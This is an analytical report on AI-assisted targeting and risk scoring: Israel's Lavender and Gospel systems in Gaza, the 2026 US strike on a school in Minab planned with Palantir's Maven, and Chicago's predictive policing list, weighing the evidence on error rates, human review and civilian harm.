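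Lavender scores people, whereas "Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people officers have already marked as targets. It sends an alert when a target enters a particular place, usually his family's home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses such a tool but could not confirm any other technical details.

According to the published accounts, officers took names from Lavender and entered them into "Where's Daddy?". When that program sent an alert, they compared the estimated number of civilians in the house with a limit, and the air force bombed the house if the estimate was within it. Some accounts describe the programs' roles differently. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary published by Opinio Juris, summarises allegations that the Gospel tracked junior militants to their family homes. The Washington Post describes the Gospel as an umbrella system that received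 estimates from the other programs. An outsider who knows that a bomb hit a militant's house therefore cannot tell which software, if any, generated the target.

Israel began to find targets much faster. Aviv Kohavi, who had just retired as the military's chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and the machine produced 100 a day. In the eleven-day war of 2021, the military used data science to hit 450 targets. On 2 November 2023, it announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000. By mid-December, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), and the military said AI had selected many of them.

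The words "helped" and "many" are vague. At Kohavi's rate, the Gospel would have produced about 2,600 targets between 7 October and 2 November, far fewer than 12,000. It may have produced targets much faster during the war, or many of the 12,000 may have come from the bank that analysts had filled over the years. The Washington Post reports that the military first drew on that bank and turned to the Gospel when the bank ran low.

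### What six officers said about Lavender

The main public source on Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation the Israeli-Palestinian magazine published that April with Local Call, its Hebrew-language sister site. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had first-hand involvement with AI targeting. The Guardian also ran the story, but Fortune reported that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the paper, so its coverage is not independent confirmation.

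In earlier wars, the officers said, the military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer had to assemble evidence on each one. After 7 October it decided to make every member of Hamas's military wing a target for bombing at home, whatever his rank. That policy required tens of thousands of names, which the military did not have. "We didn't know who the junior operatives were," said a senior officer whom the magazine calls B.

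Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. B. said this was the peak and that the number changed with the definition of a Hamas operative. A military intelligence database that became public in 2025 lists 47,653 people as active members of Hamas's military wing or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The size of Lavender's list therefore does not by itself show that the system flagged too many people.

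A better reason for concern came from a source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender. He said the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. Human Rights Watch had feared such label errors but had no evidence of them. This is one anonymous man's account, but B. independently described the likely consequence, saying that the system flagged police officers and civil defence personnel when the definition was broad.

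About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The military then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. The 90 per cent is Lavender's precision, meaning the share of people it selected who were affiliated with Hamas. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were listed by mistake.

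The real number may have been higher. The magazine says in one place that the sample tested affiliation with Hamas and in another that the remaining 10 per cent did not belong to its military wing. An unarmed official could meet the first standard but not the second. B. also said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". As in the invented case, the names added at the lower threshold are likely to be much less reliable, and a check made at a higher threshold would not measure how much less.

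The officers said that, for junior militants, the only human check required before bombing a home was whether the target was male. Hamas's military wing has no women, so a female voice meant that the system had probably made a mistake. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each nomination, handled dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human". The check could not catch what he thought was the most common error, which occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

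More errors could arise between the alert and the bombing. One officer told +972 Magazine about a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere with his family before the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were inside. Three of the officers said they had witnessed a strike on a family's home when the intended target was not there.

The investigation also describes how many civilians the military would accept killing. One officer said the limit for a junior militant in the early weeks was 20, and another said it was 15. B. said it fell to five at one point and then rose again. The limit was far higher for senior commanders. B. said officers expected to kill more than 100 civilians in a strike on a battalion commander in December 2023, and another source said the military had authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill a brigade commander, Ayman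 Nofal. By comparison, an American general who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State said he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, and that the usual allowance for a low-level commander was zero.

The limit only protects civilians if the estimate is accurate. The officers said software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. A house with ten residents counted as five people if half the neighbourhood had gone. If everyone in one such house had moved into another next door, the software would still count five people in each, although one was empty and the other held twenty. An accurate count would have ruled out a strike on the full house under a limit of fifteen.

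These allegations concern different practices, and fewer than six people stand behind some of them.

| Allegation | Who made it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender's scores put some 37,000 people on a list | Four officers | Choosing targets by shared features, if nobody then investigated each person |
| About 10% of those on the list did not belong there | B. and other officers, citing internal checks | Error, which can occur without class treatment; accepting it wholesale is approval without looking at the individual |
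| Some 20 seconds per nomination, mainly to confirm a male voice | B. for the time; several officers for the check | Approval without looking at the individual |
| 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | Two officers | Setting permitted harm by category |

The officers also disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One of them, E., said it happened only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the sources also said that the military gave permission to adopt Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and one said that officers put everyone Lavender had marked into the tracking systems some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. If E. is right about the dates, much of the bombing happened before the military gave that permission. By April 2024, according to the sources, the military had stopped generating junior targets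 in bulk for strikes on homes.

### The military's answer

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said its information systems only help analysts gather and study intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition and the IDF's own further restrictions. It described Lavender as "simply a database", not a list of approved targets.

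The IDF also said that members of an armed group's military wing are lawful targets under a rule that all law-abiding states apply, and that its policy on this did not change during the war. It said that its procedures require assessing the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually, rather than by category. According to the IDF, commanders must judge a strike by what they know beforehand, not by its results, and they do not attack when the harm would be excessive. It called unguided bombs standard weaponry, and said that aircraft systems calculate where to release them and that the clear majority of its munitions were guided. It denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It blamed Hamas for placing fighters and military equipment in homes, hospitals and schools, a practice the six officers confirmed to some degree. The IDF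 also said that it investigates exceptional incidents.

The IDF's denial that it used any predictive system is hard to accept as stated. The head of AI at Unit 8200 had described such a system the year before in a lecture at Tel Aviv University, and +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides from it. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. Perhaps the IDF meant that software ranks people and only analysts identify them, or that it no longer used the tool. Both explanations are consistent with the lecture, but they would not rebut the allegation that officers treated the ranking as an identification.

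The rest of the reply mostly describes rules. A directive requiring analysts to check each target does not show whether most officers obeyed it or ignored it under pressure. The statement that policy did not change also contradicts the officers less directly than it seems to. A junior fighter was a lawful target before the war as well. The officers describe a change in whether the military would bomb him at home and how many of the people around him it would accept killing.

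The officers said that the limit on civilian deaths replaced any weighing of the particular case, while the IDF said that commanders weigh every case. Later evidence supports the officers' claim that there was a numerical limit. The Washington Post cites a figure of about 15 civilians per low-level militant from Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, and a figure of 20 from the New York Times. A former legal adviser to the military told the Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. But because the witnesses are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell whether different organisations spoke to different soldiers. Even a high limit is also compatible with the IDF's account if officers still weighed each case, so the most damaging allegation, that they did not, still depends on the testimony of the people making it.

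### Seconds or hours

The Washington Post's findings complicate both accounts. In the early days of the war, about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the military's target centre, and vetting a nomination from the Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, a Lavender prediction needed support from two pieces of intelligence from human sources. Two people said the military reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza Division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male.

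In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how West Point cadets use advice from algorithms, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) write that early reports of reviewers having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They argue that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted, meaning Israel's rules of engagement (the orders that tell soldiers when they may use force). The only source they cite is this Washington Post investigation.

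That source supports them in part. If vetting took at least three minutes, 20 seconds cannot have been the general rule. But the article also reports strikes with no corroboration and periods when a target's being male was corroboration enough, and it does not give the time those decisions took. B. was describing his own work on junior militants after the military had decided to trust the list, whereas the Post's range covers nominations of buildings as well as people. Both accounts could be accurate for different units or weeks, so the footnote overstates the evidence by treating the longer times as a refutation.

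The accounts differ less about the commanders than the footnote suggests. In +972 Magazine's account too, commanders approved the lists knowing that about one name in ten was wrong, and officers hurried because their superiors were shouting for more targets. Fast review is compatible with a policy of accepting errors, and here the officers say that the policy led to the fast review.

The review times also don't establish whether the typical target received a real review, because the number of nominations near each end of the range is unknown. If 300 soldiers each spent eight hours a day only checking a list of 37,000 names, they would finish in less than a day at three minutes a name, but would need about eleven weeks at five hours a name.

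The Post reports that soldiers reviewing targets used facial recognition to compare photographs of people inside their homes with images of Hamas members in the Lavender database. This could reduce the errors caused by shared phones, since it can show whether the man in the house is the man on the list, but not whether he was listed correctly. Some soldiers worried about this because nobody was confirming that the people they matched were still active members.

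### The civilian share of the dead

+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian in August 2025, compared an Israeli military intelligence database with the Gaza Health Ministry's death toll, using figures from that May. The database listed about 8,900 members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad as dead, 7,330 with certainty and 1,570 as probable. The ministry had counted about 53,000 dead. If everyone else killed was a civilian, civilians made up 83 per cent of the dead, or 86 per cent if only the certain cases are counted as militants.

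The main objection is that the database contains only militants whom the military could name. It omits members whose bodies nobody identified and people who fought without belonging to either group, as the magazine's own sources acknowledged. If the dead included 5,000 such unlisted fighters, the civilian share would fall to 74 per cent. If recent studies are right that the Health Ministry's total misses many deaths, the share could instead be higher. With 20,000 further civilian deaths and no more militants, it would be 88 per cent. The true share could therefore be above or below 83 per cent, so "at least 83 per cent" is too firm.

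The military dismisses the Health Ministry's data as full of inconsistencies because Hamas controls the ministry, although Local Call reported in 2024 that the military itself considered the totals reliable. When asked about the database, the military first described how it counts dead militants and did not dispute the finding. Three weeks later it asked to rephrase its answer and called the figures incorrect, without explaining why. Israeli officials had publicly given much higher numbers of dead militants. The outgoing chief of staff said 20,000 in January 2025, and an Israeli research centre said 23,000 that June, citing military sources. Even if 23,000 of the 53,000 dead were militants, 57 per cent would be civilians.

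The higher numbers appear to be less reliable. An official security source said that before the database came into use, the count relied largely on commanders reporting how many "terrorists" they had killed. +972 Magazine and Local Call investigated one case in which a battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 dead Palestinians as terrorists, though one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. This resembles the American method that Becker and Shane described, in which dead men counted as combatants unless someone cleared them. The 83 per cent calculation instead counts a dead person as a civilian unless military intelligence had identified him as a militant. That is closer to the legal presumption, but it also assigns people to a class without evidence about each of them.

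Therese Pettersson of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which tracks deaths in wars worldwide, said that such a share would be unusually high for a war as a whole. The share does not isolate the effect of AI, because it covers nineteen months of air strikes and ground fighting, and for most of that time, if the officers are right, the military was not bombing Lavender's junior targets on a large scale. It also does not measure how often strikes killed the maximum number of civilians permitted. The database and the Health Ministry's total imply about five civilians killed for each named militant, well below the permitted 15 or 20, but that average includes militants who died in ground combat with no civilians nearby.

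### What the software did and what the rules allowed

According to these accounts, software supplied names and buildings, sent alerts and estimated how many people were at home. People decided to bomb targets of every rank at home. They also chose the threshold, reduced the corroboration required, set the number of civilians they were willing to kill and chose unguided bombs for junior targets. +972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, lists the AI system as one contributor to the destruction, along with wider permission to bomb non-military targets and looser limits on civilian harm. In the magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch says that the technology is a problem but that how the military uses it comes down to human decisions.

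That is right about who decided, but the software also mattered, because the bombing the officers describe needed both a list of targets and permission to act on it. The military could not have carried out a policy of bombing tens of thousands of junior militants at home without some way to find them, and by B.'s account it did not know who they were. The list alone was not enough, since Lavender existed before the war and the officers say the military used it only as an auxiliary tool then.

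When two causes multiply each other, no calculation can divide the result neatly between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army without AI makes 100 strikes and kills one civilian in each. Software that finds more targets raises the number of strikes to 1,000, and looser rules raise the deaths per strike to five. The software alone would add 900 deaths, and the looser rules alone would add 400. Together they add 4,900. The remaining 3,600 deaths occur only because the army had both, so they can't be attributed to either AI or policy alone.

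For Gaza, even the data needed for such a calculation are missing. They would include, for each strike, who or what nominated the target, what score he had, what the reviewer checked and how many people died. UN figures show that 6,120 of those killed in the first month, more than half, belonged to 1,340 families. That fits the officers' account of bombing people at home, but does not identify the system behind any strike. Data on the military's computing do not identify it either. AP (2025) found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI tools reached nearly 200 times its pre-war level in March 2024, but that was long after the period in which E. places the mass strikes on junior militants, and commercial AI has many uses besides targeting.

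Some of the missing records may not exist. The officers said that the military dropped its usual check after strikes on junior militants, so it often did not know whether it had killed the target or how many others had died. The Washington Post reported that analysts could look up the data behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not include whether a nomination came from an algorithm or a human source. One former senior official doubted that the people who wrote the reports always knew the source.

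## What did the US strikes on Iran in 2026 show?

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. American planners used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by Palantir. On the first morning, American missiles destroyed a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. An American database still listed the building as a military site. No published account suggests that anyone had scored the people who died, whereas in Gaza the dispute was largely about whether a score had identified the right man.

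### What Maven does

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) traces the system back to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme of the 2010s that helped analysts process huge amounts of video. (CENTCOM is US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.) Google withdrew from the project in 2018 under pressure from its employees, and Palantir took over. Maven's three main functions now are to generate targets by cross-referencing public material with military databases, match those targets with munitions, and assess the damage after a strike.

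Bloomberg investigated the Minab strike and Maven's part in it in *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times. According to Bloomberg, Maven combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders. Staff can also use Maven to rank targets and plan strikes by clicking and dragging (Albergotti, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon's chief digital officer said the same work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections from one to another by hand.

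Reports disagree about the role of Claude, the language model made by Anthropic. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together and does not recommend targets. The outlet points out that Maven could already combine data and assess damage before large language models existed. Albergotti likewise describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents. But in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reports that several sources told CNN that tools like Claude had sifted the data to flag potential targets. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

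Some of this disagreement may be about words. A model that summarises files can influence which sites get a commander's attention even if another program draws up the list. The Decoder's figure is harder to accept, because it is close to the number of targets that American forces hit that day, and many of those probably came from lists that people had compiled over years. The Decoder may have credited Claude with the whole system's output. None of these accounts links Claude to the choice of the school.

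American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and had reached 13,000 after a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds, but that is the pace of the strikes rather than the reviews, because planners had chosen fixed sites beforehand. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's findings, reports that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days after negotiations with Iran collapsed.

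Bloomberg's sources said that preparing target lists had taken staff hours in past conflicts, and that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Faster preparation can leave staff more time for verification, but in this case, the officials said, the order for an overwhelming first assault also shortened the time for finalising targets.

### A school in the database

The school building once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, while images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate school entrance, according to Straight Arrow News. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, adds other signs of civilian use: the watchtowers had gone, the public could enter through three new gates, the asphalt had markings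 for sport, and the walls were blue and pink. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school had a website and had been online for years, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to Central Command, kept the old military label. Bloomberg reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, complained to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the military had nevertheless kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. If he is right, people repeatedly confirmed the record while the analyst's note was in another system, which is a worse failure than losing track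 of an old entry.

The age of the images does not fully explain the mistake either. According to the Free Press Journal, the New York Times found that targeting officials had used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But by 2019, seven years before the strike, the fence had been up for at least two years and the play markings for at least one. Either the images were older than that, or they were too poor to show these details, or nobody looked for them.

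In late February 2026, the IRGC's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site and other potential targets into Maven, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. It then went through a review that traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Investigators found that those involved remained highly confident that the site was an IRGC facility.

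Several reviews offer much less protection if they all rely on the same record. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 50 per cent chance (an invented figure) of noticing a wrong label. If they check independently, all five will miss it about 3 per cent of the time. But if each only confirms that the target matches the database, five reviews are no more likely to catch the error than one.

The missiles hit the school between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., during lessons. Bloomberg reports two Tomahawk cruise missiles, and Just Security reports three. According to Just Security, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first impact and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The US government has never publicly accepted responsibility.

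The reported death tolls differ, and nobody has made a final count. Amnesty International gives 156 dead, including 120 children. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children, and Defense One gives 175. Iranian state media's figure of 168 has been reported in two ways. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report published by Gulf News, gives it as the total number of dead. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) gives it as the number of children alone and adds 14 teachers, for a total of 182. One of the two is presumably a misreading. If 168 is the total, the estimates are fairly close together.

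### The label on a building

The pupils and teachers died because of the class the military had assigned to their school. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that their phones, movements or contacts mattered. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers, and others came from local families in a mostly Baluch city, according to an AP report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Nothing indicates that planners knew or cared about either fact. The strike is therefore poor evidence that the American military, or its software, treats a people as a target.

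It does resemble the practice of approving targets without looking at the individual case. Under the law of war, whether an object is military depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack, and a school is presumed civilian if there is doubt. A reviewer who checks only an old label has not established whether the object is military at that time.

The label may also have distorted the estimate of civilian harm. As Just Security points out, an officer who believed that the building was an unoccupied military facility could have expected almost no civilian deaths, so the strike would have looked proportionate. The same error would have made the target appear lawful and left the children out of the estimate. In the American drone campaign, officials reportedly assumed that men near a target were combatants, which would also have lowered the estimate of civilian deaths.

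A wrong map can lead to the same result without any AI. Just Security cites the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which reportedly relied on an outdated map. In Minab, Maven may have changed how many old records reached commanders in a few days, and how much checking the staff believed a person or a system had already done.

### Misplaced trust or an ignored warning?

Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven. Those personnel expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about potential targets, though it is not clear why. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault.

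These two statements are compatible. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but that users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract promises. If the staff thought Maven checked the age of the intelligence and Palantir thought the staff did, each could have done what it considered its job without anyone making the check. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence and flag anything that might disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work said the new functions had already caught some anomalies. The additions suggest that such a check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had agreed to supply it.

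CNN gave a quite different account in July 2026. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that the military's databases carried warnings that information on some Iranian targets was out of date and needed review, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency". Straight Arrow News identifies the databases as the Modernized Integrated Database and its intended replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, which uses AI.

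Yuan (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a report by China's Xinhua agency, relays more of what CNN's sources said. Pentagon leaders pressed subordinates for targets in the last phase before the war and for weeks after it began, so analysts first updated the records of the most dangerous and mobile targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority records had not been updated when the bombing started, and some were ten years old. "It was obviously old info," one source said of the intelligence behind the strike.

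Checking missile launchers before naval buildings made some sense, because a launcher can move overnight. But many buildings change use over ten years, so postponing the check on a fixed site is reasonable only if the strike is postponed too.

Bloomberg describes people who trusted a machine too much, while CNN describes people who ignored a machine's warnings. If CNN is right, more deference to the databases would have saved the school. Both accounts may be accurate. A planner could have trusted Maven while a commander ignored the warnings. The same officer could also have done both, ignoring a notice that a record was old because they believed Maven had since compared it with newer intelligence.

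The accounts call for different remedies. If the problem was misplaced trust, the military needs to tell users exactly what the software checks. If someone ignored a warning, better training in the software's limits would not help much, and the system should perhaps block an outdated record until someone has reviewed it. But if half the list carried the same warning, commanders would have had to postpone half the strikes or find many more analysts.

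Both accounts are hard to verify because they rely on anonymous officials, some of whom may have reason to blame the software or commanders, or to deflect blame from their own office. Bloomberg's sources took part in the inquiry, which gives their account some weight. But one strike cannot show how often reviewers trust software too much, which experiments are better suited to measure.

### Were humans to blame rather than AI?

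The former military officials and others who spoke to Albergotti blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. They appear to be right about the origin of the error, since people assigned the label and failed to correct it. Albergotti also argues that AI would be unlikely to make such a mistake, because software could have compared satellite images or found the school through an internet search.

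That is a claim about what software could have done if someone had asked it to. Albergotti himself says that human reviewers look over the targets in the last day or two before a strike and normally ask for a computer comparison of old and new images if they notice an anomaly. Reviewers who saw nothing wrong would therefore not have asked for the comparison, which was the tool most likely to reveal the new wall.

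Blaming either humans or AI also overlooks how one can affect the other. Just Security suggests that if Maven took in old target labels without verifying them, it may have made an existing error look like a confident analytical finding. Bloomberg later reported that some staff expected Maven to catch outdated data. This makes the suggestion more plausible, but the report does not show that those staff handled the Minab target.

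Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal decisions. Every published account of Minab is consistent with that statement. Human approval did not protect the school, because the people who gave it were either misinformed or willing to take the risk. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties had often come from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors, and that armies rarely ask developers for features that prevent civilian harm.

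### The missing civilian-harm review

The Pentagon used to employ people whose job was to challenge such assumptions. The Biden administration expanded its civilian-protection work after a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians whom the military had mistaken for a threat. About 200 people once did this work, according to ProPublica reporting cited by Straight Arrow News. Bloomberg's sources said that under Hegseth the Pentagon cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team shrank from ten to one. Officials later refilled a handful of posts to help with the Iran campaign.

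No member of a civilian-protection team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. They include mapping the civilian surroundings, estimating how many non-combatants are present and looking for less dangerous ways to strike. The officials attributed the lack of a review to the cuts and to a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations, so restoring the staff alone would not have been enough.

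Nobody knows whether such a review would have saved the school. A reviewer who mapped the area from recent images or public listings would have had a good chance of finding it, but one who started from the main database might have repeated the error. Reviewing every target would also have taken a long time. If each review took one hour, a team of ten would need 100 hours each to review 1,000 targets, and one person would need about 25 working weeks.

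That calculation assumes that the work starts only when war is near. The Minab site had been in American records for years. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets differs from a response to an attack, especially when a state chooses when to begin. The law requires only feasible precautions, but it is hard to argue that checking one fixed building was never feasible in that time.

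### The UN's finding and the unpublished inquiry

On 17 September 2026, a fact-finding mission of independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. The experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that it was not destroyed by an errant missile or by damage from the attack on the base next door. Planners may still not have known it was a school. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States had acted recklessly, while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

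The difference between Bloomberg's account and CNN's bears on whether officers were reckless. A commander who approves a target after a warning that the record is out of date knows that he is taking a risk. An officer who believes that software has checked the record may be careless without being reckless. Even CNN's account does not settle this, because a commander warned that information is old may still not know that the building is a school. Before either account appeared, Just Security argued that a mistake based on stale data would probably fall short of the intent required for a war-crimes conviction, though an officer might still be guilty of neglecting a duty.

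The mission also reported that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, the forgotten label may not fully explain the strike, because planners may also have had a recent reason for it. They would then have been targeting a particular man, and the children would have died because of wrong beliefs about both who was in the building and what it was.

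The US government rejects the mission's findings. The State Department said it gave them no credibility, and the White House said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike and said in July that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

The Pentagon's inquiry could answer some of the open questions, but its findings were still unpublished in late November, O'Connor reports. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. But in July, three sources told CNN that military leaders were holding off on ordering a standard intelligence review that would help establish what went wrong (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Outsiders still do not know whether the people who used Maven to approve the target could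 see the warning in the databases.

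## What does the evidence from policing show?

Outsiders know much more about police systems than about the ones used in Gaza and Iran. Researchers have compared people on a police list with similar people who were not on it, regulators have inspected databases, and wrongly arrested people have sued and obtained their files. The police systems include lists that score known individuals, platforms that monitor whole populations, and software that matches a face in a picture to a name.

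### Chicago's list of likely victims

In 2013 the Chicago police piloted the Strategic Subject List, which was meant to reduce gun violence by identifying the people most at risk of it. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot. The Illinois Institute of Technology built the model, and its first version used only two numbers, both about other people. The first was how many of the people arrested with the subject had later become homicide victims. The second was how many homicide victims had been arrested with one of the subject's co-arrestees but never with the subject.

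Suppose the police once arrested a man with three others for drinking in a park, and two of the three have since died in shootings. Those deaths raise his score, even if he has never hurt anyone. The score estimated his own risk of dying by homicide, not the risk he posed to others. Earlier research had found that victims tend to have links to other victims, so using those links to look for people in danger was sensible. Treating them as a reason to suspect someone would be the kind of inference from association that the Supreme Court rejected in *Ybarra*.

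Headquarters staff reviewed the scores and put 426 people on the list in March 2013. District commanders received the names with almost no instructions. Most told their officers to visit the people on the list or approach them if they saw them. Saunders and colleagues watched 48 presentations at the department's management meetings, and more than two thirds never mentioned the list. When senior officers gave advice, it included finding ways to detain people on the list for longer instead of arresting them for minor offences, although the model had picked these people out as likely victims.

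The police refused to choose the list members at random, which would have made the programme easy to evaluate. But each district had to supply names, so someone in a quiet district could be on the list with a lower score than someone left off it in a violent district. This gave Saunders and colleagues a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim and gave the most weight to those who resembled the list members in age, arrests, police contact and score. They then compared the two groups' outcomes over the next year.

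| Outcome over one year | Estimated ratio, list members to comparison group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | No |
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | No |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | No |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |
| Arrest for anything | 1.22 | No |
| Officers filed a contact card | 1.48 | Yes |
| Any interaction with police | 1.39 | Yes |

The list did not measurably protect anyone. Of the city's 405 homicide victims that year, three were on the list. Homicides across Chicago were already falling before the list appeared, and they continued to fall afterwards. When the researchers tested each of the six preceding months as a false start date for the programme, they found a significant drop every time.

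The higher rate of arrests for shootings is based on nine people from the list and five from the matched group, so it could easily shrink in a larger study. Extra police contact did not explain it. The department told the researchers that after a shooting, officers checked the list for possible suspects. Saunders and colleagues think this may have helped the police identify more perpetrators. But detectives who start with the list will find more of their suspects on it even if other people shoot just as often. The study also counted arrests rather than convictions.

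The risk figures are also easy to misread. List members were 233 times as likely to be murdered as the average Chicago resident, but more than 99 per cent of them survived the year. Of the 426 people on the list, 29 (6.8 per cent) were either a victim of a murder or shooting or arrested as a suspect in one. The developers later claimed that 29 per cent of the top 400 people in an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a large improvement, but most of the people ranked highest would still not have been involved.

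### What officers thought the score meant

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) examined the last two versions, which predicted whether someone would be the victim or the offender in a shooting. The police scored everyone they had arrested in the four years before the calculation, and by July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. Someone arrested for a non-violent misdemeanour might have one, but a shooting survivor who had never been arrested did not, because the police had no identification number for him.

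Some officers read much more into the scores. Having a score meant only that the police had arrested the person at least once in the relevant period. In the fifth version, 16.3 per cent of the people with a score were confirmed gang members, but one district commander estimated that about 95 per cent were gang members or associates, and a district intelligence officer said that all of them were. These are two officers' remarks, and nobody surveyed the rest of the force. But they show how software can produce a class that nobody intended, because the developers had ranked people by risk and some users treated anyone with a score as a gang member.

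The department made such mistakes likely. Every sworn officer could see the scores, whether or not their job required it. From March 2015, officers also wrote them into arrest reports, which prosecutors and other agencies could read. The only training material for commanders described the third version and listed a factor that the fifth no longer used. Two commanders told the inspectors they knew of no formal training. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that police also used the scores to choose people for targeted busts.

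The data also had faults. The scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019, so a man who had stayed out of trouble kept his old score. Some records showed criminal activity after the person's death, and others showed more weapons incidents in four years than in ten. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that such errors affected a small percentage of people. More generally, the model treated an arrest as proof of an offence, even if prosecutors had dropped the case or a court had acquitted the person. The department closed the programme in November 2019.

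### How police contact feeds back into a score

Critics often warn that such scores are self-confirming. Suppose two young men each carry something illegal one day in ten. One has a high score, so officers search him 20 times a year, while they search the other twice. On average, they will catch the first man twice a year and the second once in five years. A model that counts arrests will then rate the first man as ten times as risky, although both carry illegal items equally often. Officers who consult the new score will have a reason to search him even more.

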